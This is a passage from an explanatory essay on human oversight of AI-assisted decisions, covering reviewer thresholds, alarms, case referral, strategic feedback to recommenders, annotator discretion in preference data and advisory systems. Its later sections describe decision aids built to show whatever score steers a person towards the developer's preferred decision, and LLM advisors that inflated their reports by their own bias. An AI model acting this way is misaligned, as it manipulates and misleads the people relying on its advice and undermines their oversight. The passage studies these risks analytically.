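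Ruth and Omar can form the same impression of a draft and still mark it differently, because their criteria differ. If 5 per cent of drafts are faulty, Ruth's best criterion is about 2.1 and Omar's is 28.5. If both have a sensitivity of 2, Ruth flags 73 per cent of the faulty drafts and 8 per cent of the sound ones, while Omar flags 25 per cent of the faulty drafts and 0.4 per cent of the sound ones.

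*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, and defines over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. Omar relies on the software too much if judged by the designers' stakes, but exactly as much as he should if judged by his own. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) extends the approach to cover unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. When the concern is unfairness, two reviewers may also disagree about whether an output is faulty at all.

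### When the system raises an alarm

Suppose the software also checks its own drafts, with an alarm that goes off for 90 per cent of faulty drafts and 10 per cent of sound ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. The alarm goes off for 45 of the faulty drafts and 95 of the sound ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a fault from 5 per cent to 45/140, or about 32 per cent. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 5/860, or about 0.6 per cent.

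Ruth flags on the alarm alone, because the probability of a fault after an alarm is 32 per cent, well above her threshold. Omar flags only when the odds of a fault reach 3 to 2. After an alarm they are 45 to 95, so his own reading of the draft must supply a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. When the alarm is silent, Ruth needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to flag, and Omar needs one of about 257.

Each clerk should therefore use two criteria, one after an alarm and one after silence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that the best gap between them depends only on the alarm's accuracy, not on the user's skill or costs. In this example, both clerks should demand evidence 81 times as strong after silence as after an alarm. A clerk who flags few of the drafts that set off the alarm may have Omar's costs, but such costs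 can't explain why a clerk would ignore the alarm altogether. This reasoning fails if the alarm changes the cost of a mistake, as when a manager is harsher about a missed fault if the software had pointed it out.

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the most that a person and an alarm can achieve together when they draw on separate information. If each has a sensitivity of 1, the best combination reaches about 1.3. An alarm with a sensitivity of 0.5 lifts that person only to 1.08, and the same person lifts an alarm with a sensitivity of 2 only to 2.06. Their approximate formula is

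combined *d*′ ≈ √(*H*² + *A*² − 0.3*HA*)

where *H* is the person's sensitivity and *A* the alarm's. Real gains are probably smaller, because people and alarms often rely on the same information.

A person working with an alarm can also do worse than she would alone if she trusts a poor alarm too much, or worse than the alarm would alone if she keeps overruling a very good one. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people made both mistakes, giving too little weight to good aids and continuing to respond to worthless ones.

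Tasks closer to field work show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid improved detection by novices but not by certified screeners, who were much better to begin with. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, so this result is suggestive at most. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that valid cues helped more on difficult tasks, but this advantage was less clear when the aid's reliability varied from trial to trial. False cues can also do harm, and *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports more false alarms with incorrect computer marks than with no marks.

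### An alarm built for someone else's costs

Meyer and Kuchar's calculations assume that the user and the system value outcomes in the same way. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment without that assumption. Thirty students sorted items on a screen, of which 40 per cent were defective. They gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student worked with two systems that showed a red or green light. Both systems had a sensitivity of 2.3, compared with the students' own 1.0.

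One system's criterion for turning red suited the students' point scheme. The other turned red on very weak evidence, which would suit a designer who thought a miss was 50 times as bad as a false alarm. It caught 99.6 per cent of defective items but also turned red for 65 per cent of sound ones, so only about half of its red lights were for defective items.

With the matching system, the students reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, slightly below what the system achieved alone. With the mismatched system, they reached 1.0, no better than without a system. Ideal users would have reached 2.3 and 1.4, so much of the loss came from the alarm's setting rather than the students' mistakes. Their one large mistake was to keep rejecting items on a green light, although green was right 99 per cent of the time.

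The students also rated the mismatched system's ability to tell good items from bad at 3.6 out of 7 and the other system's at 5.9, although both were equally good at it. Users may well mistake a difference in costs for a lack of competence. Showing probabilities would have avoided part of the problem, because a red or green light leaves out the information that a user with a different threshold needs.

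An earlier paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), proposed measuring a person's contribution as the share of the uncertainty about her decision that remains once the system's classification is known. By this measure, the students contributed 43 per cent with the matching system and 85 per cent with the mismatched one. Their results were much worse with the mismatched system, so a larger human contribution is not necessarily an improvement.

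### Effort and the meaning of a low flag rate

Reading a draft takes effort, so a clerk may sensibly skip it. Suppose a careful reading always reveals any fault and costs each clerk 0.03. When the alarm is silent, approving a draft unread costs Ruth 0.052 on average and Omar 0.012, so Ruth reads it and Omar doesn't. When the alarm sounds, the best decision without reading costs Ruth 0.68 and Omar 0.64, so both read. The log records an approval whether or not anyone has read the draft, and approval rates for coding agents have the same problem.

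Flagging can take effort too. If each flag requires a form that costs *f* to fill in, the threshold becomes

[*C*(false alarm) + *f*] / [*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)]

A form that costs Ruth 3 raises her threshold from 0.1 to 0.4, so the alarm alone no longer leads her to flag a draft. A form that costs her 5 raises it to 0.6, and she then marks every draft the same way Omar would without a form.

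Each clerk in this table follows the best rule for their situation, without help from an alarm, and each flags 1.6 per cent of drafts. A manager who sees that rate therefore can't tell why a clerk flags so few.

| Clerk's situation | Sensitivity | Drafts that are faulty | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's costs | 2 | 5% | 25% |
| Ruth's costs, plus a form that costs 5 | 2 | 5% | 25% |
| Ruth's costs, poor at spotting faults | 0.38 | 5% | 4% |
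| Ruth's costs, few faults to find | 2 | 0.9% | 40% |

Where faults are rare, nothing needs fixing. In other cases, the company could change the consequences of mistakes for Omar, shorten the form, or train the clerk who can't spot faults. That clerk may also need a better display. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) asks whether signs of trouble are accessible, observable and timely for the person, as well as whether she can recognise them.

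The company could narrow down the explanation by planting drafts whose quality it already knows. Sensitivity is *z*(share of faulty drafts flagged) − *z*(share of sound drafts flagged), where *z* converts a share into standard deviations. If few faults are planted, a reviewer may catch them all, which would give an infinite sensitivity, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of drafts. Four faults caught out of four then count as 4.5/5, or 90 per cent.

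Such a test identifies the clerk with poor sensitivity, but it can't separate costs from beliefs. Someone with Ruth's costs who thinks only 0.4 per cent of drafts are faulty has the same criterion as Omar. To tell them apart, the company would have to change something, for example announce the true fault rate and watch who starts to flag more.

### Which cases to send to a busy person

Workload affects a person's accuracy as well as her willingness to look. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, let a person's error rates depend on how many cases she receives at once, and worked out which cases a system should refer to her. In their example, some objects on a radar screen are hostile. The penalty is 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss, so an object should be classified as hostile when the probability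 that it is hostile exceeds 0.4.

The system estimates the probability that each object is hostile. It then calculates each object's referral index, which is the expected cost if the system decides minus the expected cost if the person does. For each possible workload, it picks the objects with the highest indices and adds up their indices. It then chooses the workload with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the lowest expected cost in their model.

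A person who follows the experiment's decision rule exactly catches 87 per cent of hostile objects and mislabels 4.6 per cent of the others. For an object with a 0.4 chance of being hostile, the system's best decision has an average cost of 4.8 and hers about 0.8, so referring the object to her reduces the average cost by 4. For an object with a 0.05 chance, referral reduces it by only about 0.2. If she receives 15 objects but has time for only 10, and the software labels the rest at random, referring the 0.4 object reduces the average cost by 2.6, while referring the 0.05 object increases it.

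Kaza and colleagues compared this method with blind referral, which sent seven randomly chosen objects per round. The 14 participants whose results they analysed all used both methods, and costs were clearly lower with the targeted method. In simulations, its costs were at least 15 per cent lower than those of blind referral. A version that kept the workload constant but still chose which objects to refer did almost as well, which suggests that the choice of objects mattered more than adjusting their number.

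The workload estimates may be too optimistic. They came from an earlier group of 28 people, and Kaza and colleagues dropped the ten who finished less than 55 per cent of their tasks, who were probably the most affected by the load. Participants also followed a decision rule the researchers supplied and never learned what errors cost. The method could handle someone like Omar, because it needs only his measured error rates, not the reasons behind them. But it would still weigh his errors by the system's costs, and the experiment set the cost of referring a case to him at zero.

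### Reviewers who are not always right

Many review schemes treat the person's answer as the truth. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) have the system decide the cases with very high or very low probabilities and send the rest to a reviewer "whom we assume to be perfect". They then look for the two probability cut-offs that give the best results within a fixed budget of reviews.

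To get as many decisions right as possible with a limited number of reviews, a person should review the cases where *p* is nearest 0.5, because a perfect reviewer removes the system's whole chance of error, which is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. In Muric and Minton's simulations, further reviews bring less and less benefit but never do harm. On the probabilities from a real record-matching system, reviewing fewer than 3 per cent of pairs gave an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, above 0.985. Muric and Minton had no correct answers for those pairs, so this figure depends on reviewers being perfect and the probabilities being accurate.

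They defend the assumption as a way to isolate the effect of the cut-off points, and say that allowing for imperfect reviewers is straightforward. The algebra is easy, but allowing for reviewer error changes the advice. If the reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong on each case, review helps only when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9. Outside that range it adds errors, so a larger review budget can make the results worse.

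Experiments give little support for the assumption that reviewers are perfect. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system. They did better with the system than without it, but on average worse than the system alone, because they missed some of its errors and overturned some of its correct decisions. Those who trusted the system gained more from it but also accepted more of its mistakes. However, 46 per cent of participants matched or beat the system, and a company that could identify such people in advance would have a better case for human review.

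The assumption is about more than skill, because a perfect reviewer would also have to weigh errors by the designers' costs. Suppose the insurer sends Ruth and Omar only drafts that have an even chance of a fault, both reviewers know this, and both again have a sensitivity of 2. Omar is wrong about 16 per cent of these drafts and Ruth about 28 per cent, because she flags more than half of the sound ones to avoid missing a fault. A company that ranked its reviewers by accuracy would prefer Omar, even though at the designers' costs his decisions cost 1.01 per draft and Ruth's cost 0.35.

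Comparisons between people and systems depend on costs in the same way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared judges' decisions with those a pretrial risk score would have produced alone, over a wide range of relative costs for false positives and false negatives. The judges did better when false positives, which treat a safe defendant as a risk, were costly enough relative to false negatives.

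## What a system learns when marks are not plain reports of preference

Given his own costs, Omar, the insurance clerk, is right to approve a draft with a 30 per cent chance of a fault. But if the insurer later trains its software on the clerks' marks, the software will treat that draft as good and produce more like it.

Most systems that learn from people assume that a mark reports what the person values. In the training of language models, the assumption takes a precise form. An annotator sees two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, developers commonly assume that each response has a hidden quality *r* and that the probability of picking A is

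1 / (1 + exp[*r*(B) − *r*(A)])

If annotators pick A three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model puts A's quality about 1.1 above B's. The estimate is the same whether every annotator leans towards A or three quarters always want A and the rest always want B. The model also doesn't account for an annotator who picks B because of what she expects the system to do with her answer.

### Steering an optimiser

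Someone who did not enjoy the first *Hobbit* film might still click "like", hoping to get more fantasy films. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, where they object to treating users as "passive oracles". They tested the idea on 21 people, who each saw a curve on a screen while an algorithm with no access to the curve tried to find its highest point. In each round the algorithm picked a position and asked how high the curve was there, and the participant could give any height.

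The algorithm kept an estimate of the curve and of the uncertainty at each position, and next queried the position where the sum of the two was highest. Suppose it has found a small hill, but the real peak lies further left, in an area it hasn't queried. It now queries the low ground between the two. An accurate answer sends it back to the small hill, but an exaggerated one raises its estimate for the surrounding area, so it searches further left and finds the peak. The score was the highest true value among the queried positions, so a participant couldn't raise it just by reporting a large number.

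Colella and colleagues compared the participants' scores with those of the same algorithm receiving only true answers. The participants scored higher overall, and their scores rose faster. Their answers averaged about 20 on a scale from 0 (a true answer) to 100 (the largest distortion the screen allowed).

The evidence that understanding the algorithm made the difference is weaker. Nine participants said they knew this kind of method well, and their scores rose faster than those of the other twelve, but their overall scores were not significantly higher. Eighteen of the 21 had a background in computing, technology or engineering, so even the less knowledgeable group was not typical of the general public. In a small pilot that did not display the algorithm's estimate, people were much worse at steering. The participants could also see the whole curve, whereas few people could fully describe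 their own taste in films.

When a person successfully lies in their marks, the algorithm finds the right peak but learns the wrong curve. This is harmless unless someone needs the curve for something else.

### Naive and strategic users

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) build a general model of this problem in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. A platform first commits to an algorithm and to a set of user types that it can recognise. The user, who knows both, then chooses her marking strategy. A naive user gives whichever response benefits her most at that moment, so she behaves the same way under every algorithm. A strategic user works out what the platform will eventually conclude from each strategy. She then picks the one whose recommendations benefit her most in the long run, after subtracting the effort of departing from her natural behaviour.

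In their example, a film service recognises three types of viewer, who like only horror, only comedy or everything. Suppose, with invented counts, that it has ten films of each genre and a viewer likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If she is naive, she clicks on all ten films she likes. One click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type, so the service classifies her as liking everything and shows her both genres equally. She then likes 50 of every 100 films it recommends. If she ignores the two comedies, the service classifies her as liking only horror and shows her horror 99 per cent of the time, and she likes about 79 of every 100.

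The service gains too, because it earns from clicks and she clicks more often. Her false marks make up for its crude list of types. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic marking never lowers the platform's payoff when the two sides have identical payoffs. The same holds when the platform gains the same amount from a response to any item, while the user gains from some items and loses the same amount from others. Both results assume that the platform does not change its algorithm.

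Her record can mislead the platform when it tries to predict how she would respond to a different feed. Suppose the platform considers showing fewer films that it classes as toxic, and these include many of the horror films she likes. Her record contains no clicks on comedies, so the platform predicts that she will click less. But she might start clicking on the comedies she likes, and the feed would then show her more of them. Cen and colleagues prove that in some cases the platform predicts a loss from such a change but would actually gain.

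A richer model of users doesn't reliably solve this. For some users, the prediction can still be almost as wrong as possible, even if the platform's model can describe nearly any behaviour and the new algorithm is very close to the old one. Adding a user type can also lower the platform's payoff. The new type may fit the viewer's pretended behaviour better than "only horror" does but come with a feed she dislikes, so she has to pretend in some other way.

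Naive users cause far fewer problems, since their behaviour doesn't depend on the algorithm. Cen and colleagues therefore want platforms to remove the reasons for strategic marking, for example by offering several algorithms or better ways to give feedback. They call a platform trustworthy if users gain nothing by being strategic and naive users get at least some minimum payoff. The minimum is needed because users would also gain nothing by being strategic on a service that recommended only videos everyone hates.

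### What people do when they know what counts

This model requires people to know a company's algorithm exactly. Nobody outside the company does, but people do act on what they believe about it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people to use a music player and analysed the results for 657. Everyone had a five-minute warm-up and then a second five-minute session. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would weigh likes and dislikes more heavily, told others that it would weigh listening time more heavily, and gave the rest no information. The player actually chose every song at random.

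People who were told that likes mattered marked 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those who were told that listening time mattered. The second group also marked about three fewer songs than people with no information, although their instructions never mentioned likes. This makes it less plausible that participants were simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The half of participants who expected personal recommendations at the end marked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to get through more music and give more feedback.

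These results show that marks depend on what people believe about the algorithm, but not that the marks were false, since someone who presses "like" more often may be reporting her taste more fully. The evidence for false marks comes from a survey after the experiment. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, for fear of hearing nothing else. About 47 per cent of answers described such a strategy on the person's usual platforms, though this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results varied widely between ten runs.

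Cen and colleagues point out that when a company tests a new algorithm by counting clicks, a rise in likes may mean that users prefer the new recommendations, or that they like them less and are working harder to correct them.

### Users who can refuse but cannot stop

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) considers people who, unlike the strategic viewer, control only part of what they do. The user's deliberate "system 2" decides whether to start on an item, and her impulsive "system 1" decides how long she continues. For example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once the singer's music starts, she listens for a long time, which counts as success for a service that maximises listening time.

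The game has four steps:

1. Each user commits to a rule for how often she will accept each kind of music. The users lead, whereas in the film example the platform committed first.
2. The service makes its best response. It knows the users' rules, estimates which type of user it is dealing with, and offers the music that should bring the most listening time over the session.
3. The user's deliberate part accepts or refuses. If she accepts, her impulsive part determines how long she listens.
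4. The service updates its estimate from the acceptance or refusal and makes the next offer.

Among themselves, the users are in a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose this listener stays for 30 minutes when the service plays the singer and 20 minutes when it plays calm music. Even if the service had correctly inferred that she prefers calm music, it would play the singer to gain the extra ten minutes. To change that, she has to refuse the singer more than a third of the time, which brings the singer's average below 20 minutes.

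If enough other users share her tastes, the service offers calm music from the start. If most of them enjoy the singer, it offers the singer first, and she has to refuse to show that her tastes differ. She gives up some enjoyment by refusing, since she likes the singer somewhat. Suppose an item by the singer is worth 8 to her and a calm one 10. If she always accepts, she gets 8 at every step. If she refuses the first offer, she gets nothing at that step and 10 at every later one, because the singer's real fans never refuse and so a single refusal identifies her.

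Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much she cares about later steps. Let γ be the value she puts now on a reward of 1 at the next step. Always accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so she should refuse if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The critical horizon is

*r*(calm) / [*r*(calm) − *r*(singer)]

which here is 10/2, or five steps. A listener who looks further ahead than that refuses once, and the service then switches to calm music. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time and loses 2 at every step for as long as the session lasts. She leads the game, as the players did against the fast-copying machine in the screen experiments, but she still ends up where the service wants her.

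The critical horizon is longest when the two options are nearly equal. If the singer were worth 9.5, the horizon would be 20 steps, but the loss at each step would be only 0.5. So a very long horizon doesn't necessarily mean a large loss in a single session, though small losses can add up over months.

Shirali's remedy is a signal with a small cost, such as an extra click to show disinterest. Suppose the click costs the listener 1. She can press the button whenever the singer comes up and still accept the music almost two thirds of the time. Her first step is then worth 8 × 2/3 − 1, or about 4.3, instead of nothing, and the critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 2.8. As the cost of the click approaches zero, the horizon falls to about 2.3.

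This theoretical result assumes that users know their own rewards and that the service knows their rules. The company that would have to adopt the remedy also has little reason to do so, because the service gets 20 minutes at a time instead of 30 from each impatient listener whom the button helps to steer. The same conflict could arise with a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies prolong the conversation and delay progress. Shirali mentions that a platform could instead aim for users' long-term benefit, but it would usually have to infer that benefit from their behaviour, which brings back the original difficulty.

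### Biases that more data cannot reveal

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that a record of people's choices, however long, can't separate what they want from one kind of error in how they pursue it. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at rates she doesn't know, and she moves towards the options that seem to work. An observer sees only her choices.

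Suppose an option works 40 per cent of the time, but the user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes. To her it seems to work 55 per cent of the time (0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6). If she misreads the other options in the same way, her choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options work as often as hers seem to. No method that uses only choices can tell the two users apart, however many choices are recorded.

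The proof assumes that the observer can't see the outcomes. A navigation app that records when a driver arrives has evidence beyond her choice of route, so the result applies to it less directly. A music service has no record of whether a song helped someone concentrate.

Confirmation bias is easier to expose. The surer a user with this bias is of an option, the more heavily she discounts its failures, so she may stay with a bad option forever. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can identify her by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. The main version of the test forces the user to keep choosing the option during the failures, but a gentler version lets her choose freely. Both versions require the system to give people bad results on purpose, which few companies would want to explain to their customers.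 Whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias remains an open question.

### Discretion when principles conflict

Annotators who compare responses for a living usually have little reason to steer the system, because they are marking it for other people, but they have a good deal of freedom in how they judge. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are tired and can't concentrate. Several annotators might agree that the reply should be accurate, refer the person to an expert and avoid causing alarm, but they could still choose different replies depending on which principle they put first. Buyl and colleagues call this freedom discretion, by analogy with the discretion of judges.

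To measure it, they used two public datasets of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses and each principle, the language model GPT-4o judged which response followed the principle better, or that neither did. The principles were in consensus if at least one favoured a response and none favoured the other, in conflict if they favoured different responses, and indifferent if none favoured either.

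When the principles agreed on a response, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the annotator chose the other one, which they call arbitrariness. When two principles conflicted, they counted how often the annotator sided with each. They used these counts to give every principle a priority score, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a ranking. They then compared two annotators by the share of principle pairs the two ranked in opposite orders.

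The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of comparisons. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty carried the most weight in the human labels, while being helpful and protecting free speech carried little. No principle took priority in every conflict. The table also covers reward models, which learn to predict human choices and then score a language model's responses during training.

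| Source of the marks | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Principle pairs ranked differently from human labels, HH-RLHF | Principle pairs ranked differently from human labels, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 29% | 14% | – | – |
| Two reward models trained on those labels | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with a reward model | 67% | 50% | 71% | 52% |
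| Mistral-7B, trained with a reward model | 9% | 60% | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | 1–16% | 1–8% | 35–53% | 16–25% |

The reward models reproduced the human ranking fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not, and were no closer to it than before that training. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the gap shows that a developer can't check the final model's priorities by checking the reward model alone.

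The ranking also depended on what the annotators had to judge. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which response is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. The overall label implied a different ranking from the helpfulness label for 26 per cent of principle pairs, and from the safety label for 32 per cent.

"Arbitrariness" is probably too harsh a word for the human figures. Buyl and colleagues applied their principles after the annotators had labeled the data, and Anthropic had largely let those annotators use their own intuitions about harm. Someone who went against all the principles that applied may have followed a sensible one that wasn't on the list. The analysis also treats all the human labels in a dataset as if one annotator had made them. It shows that people as a group rank principles differently from particular models, but it can't show how individual people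 differ. If a principle wins half its conflicts, everyone could support it weakly, or some people could firmly support it while others firmly oppose it.

The results are also uncertain because a judge other than GPT-4o might have sorted the comparisons differently. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, but that consensus consisted of its own judgements. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) notes that models may disagree about whether a principle applies and which response it favours, even when its wording is fixed.

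*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement between annotators to the material (an ambiguous sentence), the task (an unclear question) or the annotators themselves, whose preferences differ and who make mistakes. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. The 29 per cent figure for HH-RLHF could include all of these kinds of disagreement. Buyl and colleagues want datasets to record the reasons for each choice, which would help to tell them apart, especially if annotators saw some pairs twice. An annotator who picks the same response for the same reason a week later probably ranks the principles that way, while one who switches may just have made a mistake the first time.

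## Recommendations designed to change the person's decision

When a loan manager reads an applicant's credit score and then sets the terms himself, the system that produces the score can influence his decision only through that score. Developers usually train such systems to be accurate, but they could instead train one to show whatever score leads the manager to the decision they want. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, work out how much control this would give developers and what happens once the manager notices.

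### Choosing a score for its effect

Their model has three numbers between 0 and 1 for each applicant: the ideal decision *m* according to the system's objective, the recommendation *n*, and the person's decision *y*. The system calculates *m* from the applicant's whole file. The person sees only *n* and some of the applicant's features, *x*′, and decides

*y* = *g*(*n*, *x*′)

where *g* is his decision function, which gives his response to every possible recommendation. An honest system sets *n* = *m*. A steering system looks for the *n* that makes *y* equal to *m*.

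People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. The manager in Xu and Dean's loan example does so according to the formula

*g*(*n*) = √*n* / [√*n* + √(1 − *n*)]

which amounts to taking the square root of the odds. An applicant with a 0.8 chance of repaying has odds of 4 to 1. The manager treats these as 2 to 1, or 0.67, and sets terms that are too cautious for the company's profits. To bring him back to 4 to 1, the system has to show him 16 to 1, or 0.94. Like the machine that steered the screen players through its policy, it gets the result it was built for without changing what he is trying to do.

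The system has full control if, for every applicant, some recommendation would lead the person to make the system's ideal decision. The loan manager's decisions run from 0 to 1 as the score does, so the system can bring about any decision. If another manager never gives a self-employed applicant a decision above 0.6, whatever the score, no recommendation can get that applicant a decision of 0.8. A narrow range of decisions doesn't always prevent full control. A judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder is still controllable if the system's ideal sentence for every murder is equally harsh.

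The system also needs the function *g*, which Xu and Dean show it can learn from past cases, even if every past recommendation was honest. It needs two cases that looked the same to the person but came with different recommendations. Suppose two such applicants had scores of 0.5 and 0.8, and the manager treated them as 0.5 and 0.67. The odds in the score rose fourfold while the odds in his decision only doubled, which shows that he responded to the square root of the odds. Such pairs occur without any experiment because the system has access to more of each file than the manager does. To learn how the features he sees affect his decisions, the system also needs cases in which those features vary separately.

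Two cases are enough only because the model has no noise and the system is given the general form of *g*. A real manager's decisions vary from day to day, so a real system would need many more cases. The model also assumes that the person has no relevant information that the system lacks, which matters a great deal for whether anyone should use such a system.

### When the person notices

The loan manager misreads the odds. Suppose another manager reads them correctly but prefers to be generous, and treats every applicant as if the odds were twice as good. An applicant with an honest score of 0.5 then gets a decision of 0.67. The system responds by showing 0.33, which the manager's doubling raises to 0.5. Once he realises that the true odds are double the displayed ones, he doubles them twice, and the decision returns to 0.67. The system then shows 0.2, and after he adjusts again, it shows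 0.11.

Whichever side adjusted last gets the decision it prefers. Meanwhile, the scores move towards zero, and after the system's tenth adjustment this applicant's score is about 0.001. In the limit, almost everyone scores 0, so the manager learns almost nothing from the scores, and he gives the best possible terms to anyone who scores above 0.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) had already worked out what happens when both sides anticipate each other instead of taking turns. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when sending the message doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it.

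Suppose a lender's software calculates exactly what share of the requested loan an applicant can afford, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The manager wants to lend exactly that share. The company wants to grow, so it has built the software to aim for 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share lent and its own ideal share, and the manager knows about the 0.1 gap.

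The software can't keep giving exact advice here. If the manager believed every figure, the software's best report for an applicant who can afford 0.5 would be 0.6. Knowing this, the manager would subtract 0.1, and the software's best report would become 0.7. As long as he can work out the true share from the report, he will lend that share, and a different report would serve the software's objective better.

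A vague message can remain credible. Suppose the software reports only "low" for shares below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The manager's best responses are the midpoints of these ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. For an applicant who can afford 0.2, the software's ideal loan is 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so its best message is the true one, "low". It could exaggerate only by sending "high", which would make the loan too large. The boundary has to be at 0.3 because the software's ideal loan there is 0.4, halfway between the two loans, so both messages are equally good.

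The same reasoning gives the general pattern. Let *b* be the gap between the two aims, and let neighbouring intervals have lengths *L* and *L*′ and meet at *t*. The manager's two loans are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *L*′/2. The software is indifferent at *t* only if *t* + *b* is halfway between them, which requires

*L*′ = *L* + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. The lengths must add up to 1, so *N* intervals fit only if *N*(*N* − 1) is less than 1/(2*b*). The largest possible *N* is seven when the gap *b* is 0.01, four when it is 0.04 and two when it is 0.12. When *b* is 0.25 or more, a single interval covers everything, so the message is useless.

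Sobel and Crawford prove that, under fairly general assumptions, equilibrium messages can only take the form of intervals like these. Several equilibria usually exist, including one in which the manager ignores the message. Under some further assumptions, both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals.

Even that equilibrium leaves both sides worse off than truthful reporting would. With "low" and "high", the average cost is about 0.031 for the manager and 0.041 for the software, compared with zero and 0.01 if the software could report only the truth. The company would therefore gain by binding its own software to honest reports, perhaps by letting an outsider audit the code.

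Current language models don't give vague advice by default when their aims differ from the user's. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight of them in the software's position. The models mostly reported the true value plus their own bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. When the prompt included the right number of intervals, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, and the other four almost never did.

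This is less reassuring than it may sound because the receiver was a statistical program that learned from pairs of messages and true values, so it could subtract the bias. The models gained nothing by exaggerating, and being vague would have left them worse off. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show what models would do when vagueness benefits them. A manager who didn't know about the bias would have believed the inflated figure and lent too much.

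### When advice is costly to reject

A recommendation can change a decision even if it is honest and gives the person no new information. Bail judges in Kentucky already received a risk level for each defendant before June 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The policy did not change how officials calculated risk. Albright looked at defendants on misdemeanour charges with no risk factors at all, for whom the risk level could give judges very little information. Their rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, but Albright estimates that they had already used it in about 80 per cent of cases.

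McLaughlin and Spiess explain such effects with a principal–agent model, in which one party (the principal) designs the advice and another (the agent) makes the decision. The judge's threshold for jailing follows the same rule as the insurance clerks' threshold for flagging, except that a jail recommendation adds the fear of blame, Δ, to the cost of wrongly releasing someone. Suppose wrongly jailing costs 1, wrongly releasing costs 3 and Δ is 6. A jail recommendation then lowers the threshold from 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 to 1/(1 + 3 + 6) = 0.1. If the judge takes the recommendation into account and puts the probability that release would be wrong at 0.2, the judge chooses jail, although release would be better by the designer's costs.

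The recommendation therefore gives the judge information, which improves decisions, but it also makes one choice the default, which leads the judge to follow it too often. Fear of blame could cause this, but a judge would also behave this way if they treated the recommended action as a reference point and minded losses relative to it more than equal gains.

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the remedies with a simplified court. The judge gets one score from the hearing, and the algorithm gets another from its data. Each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a release goes wrong whenever the two add up to at least 1. In this example, a release that goes wrong and an unnecessary jailing count as equally bad. The table gives the share of wrong decisions for a judge who does not fear blame and for one who never releases anyone the algorithm recommends jailing.

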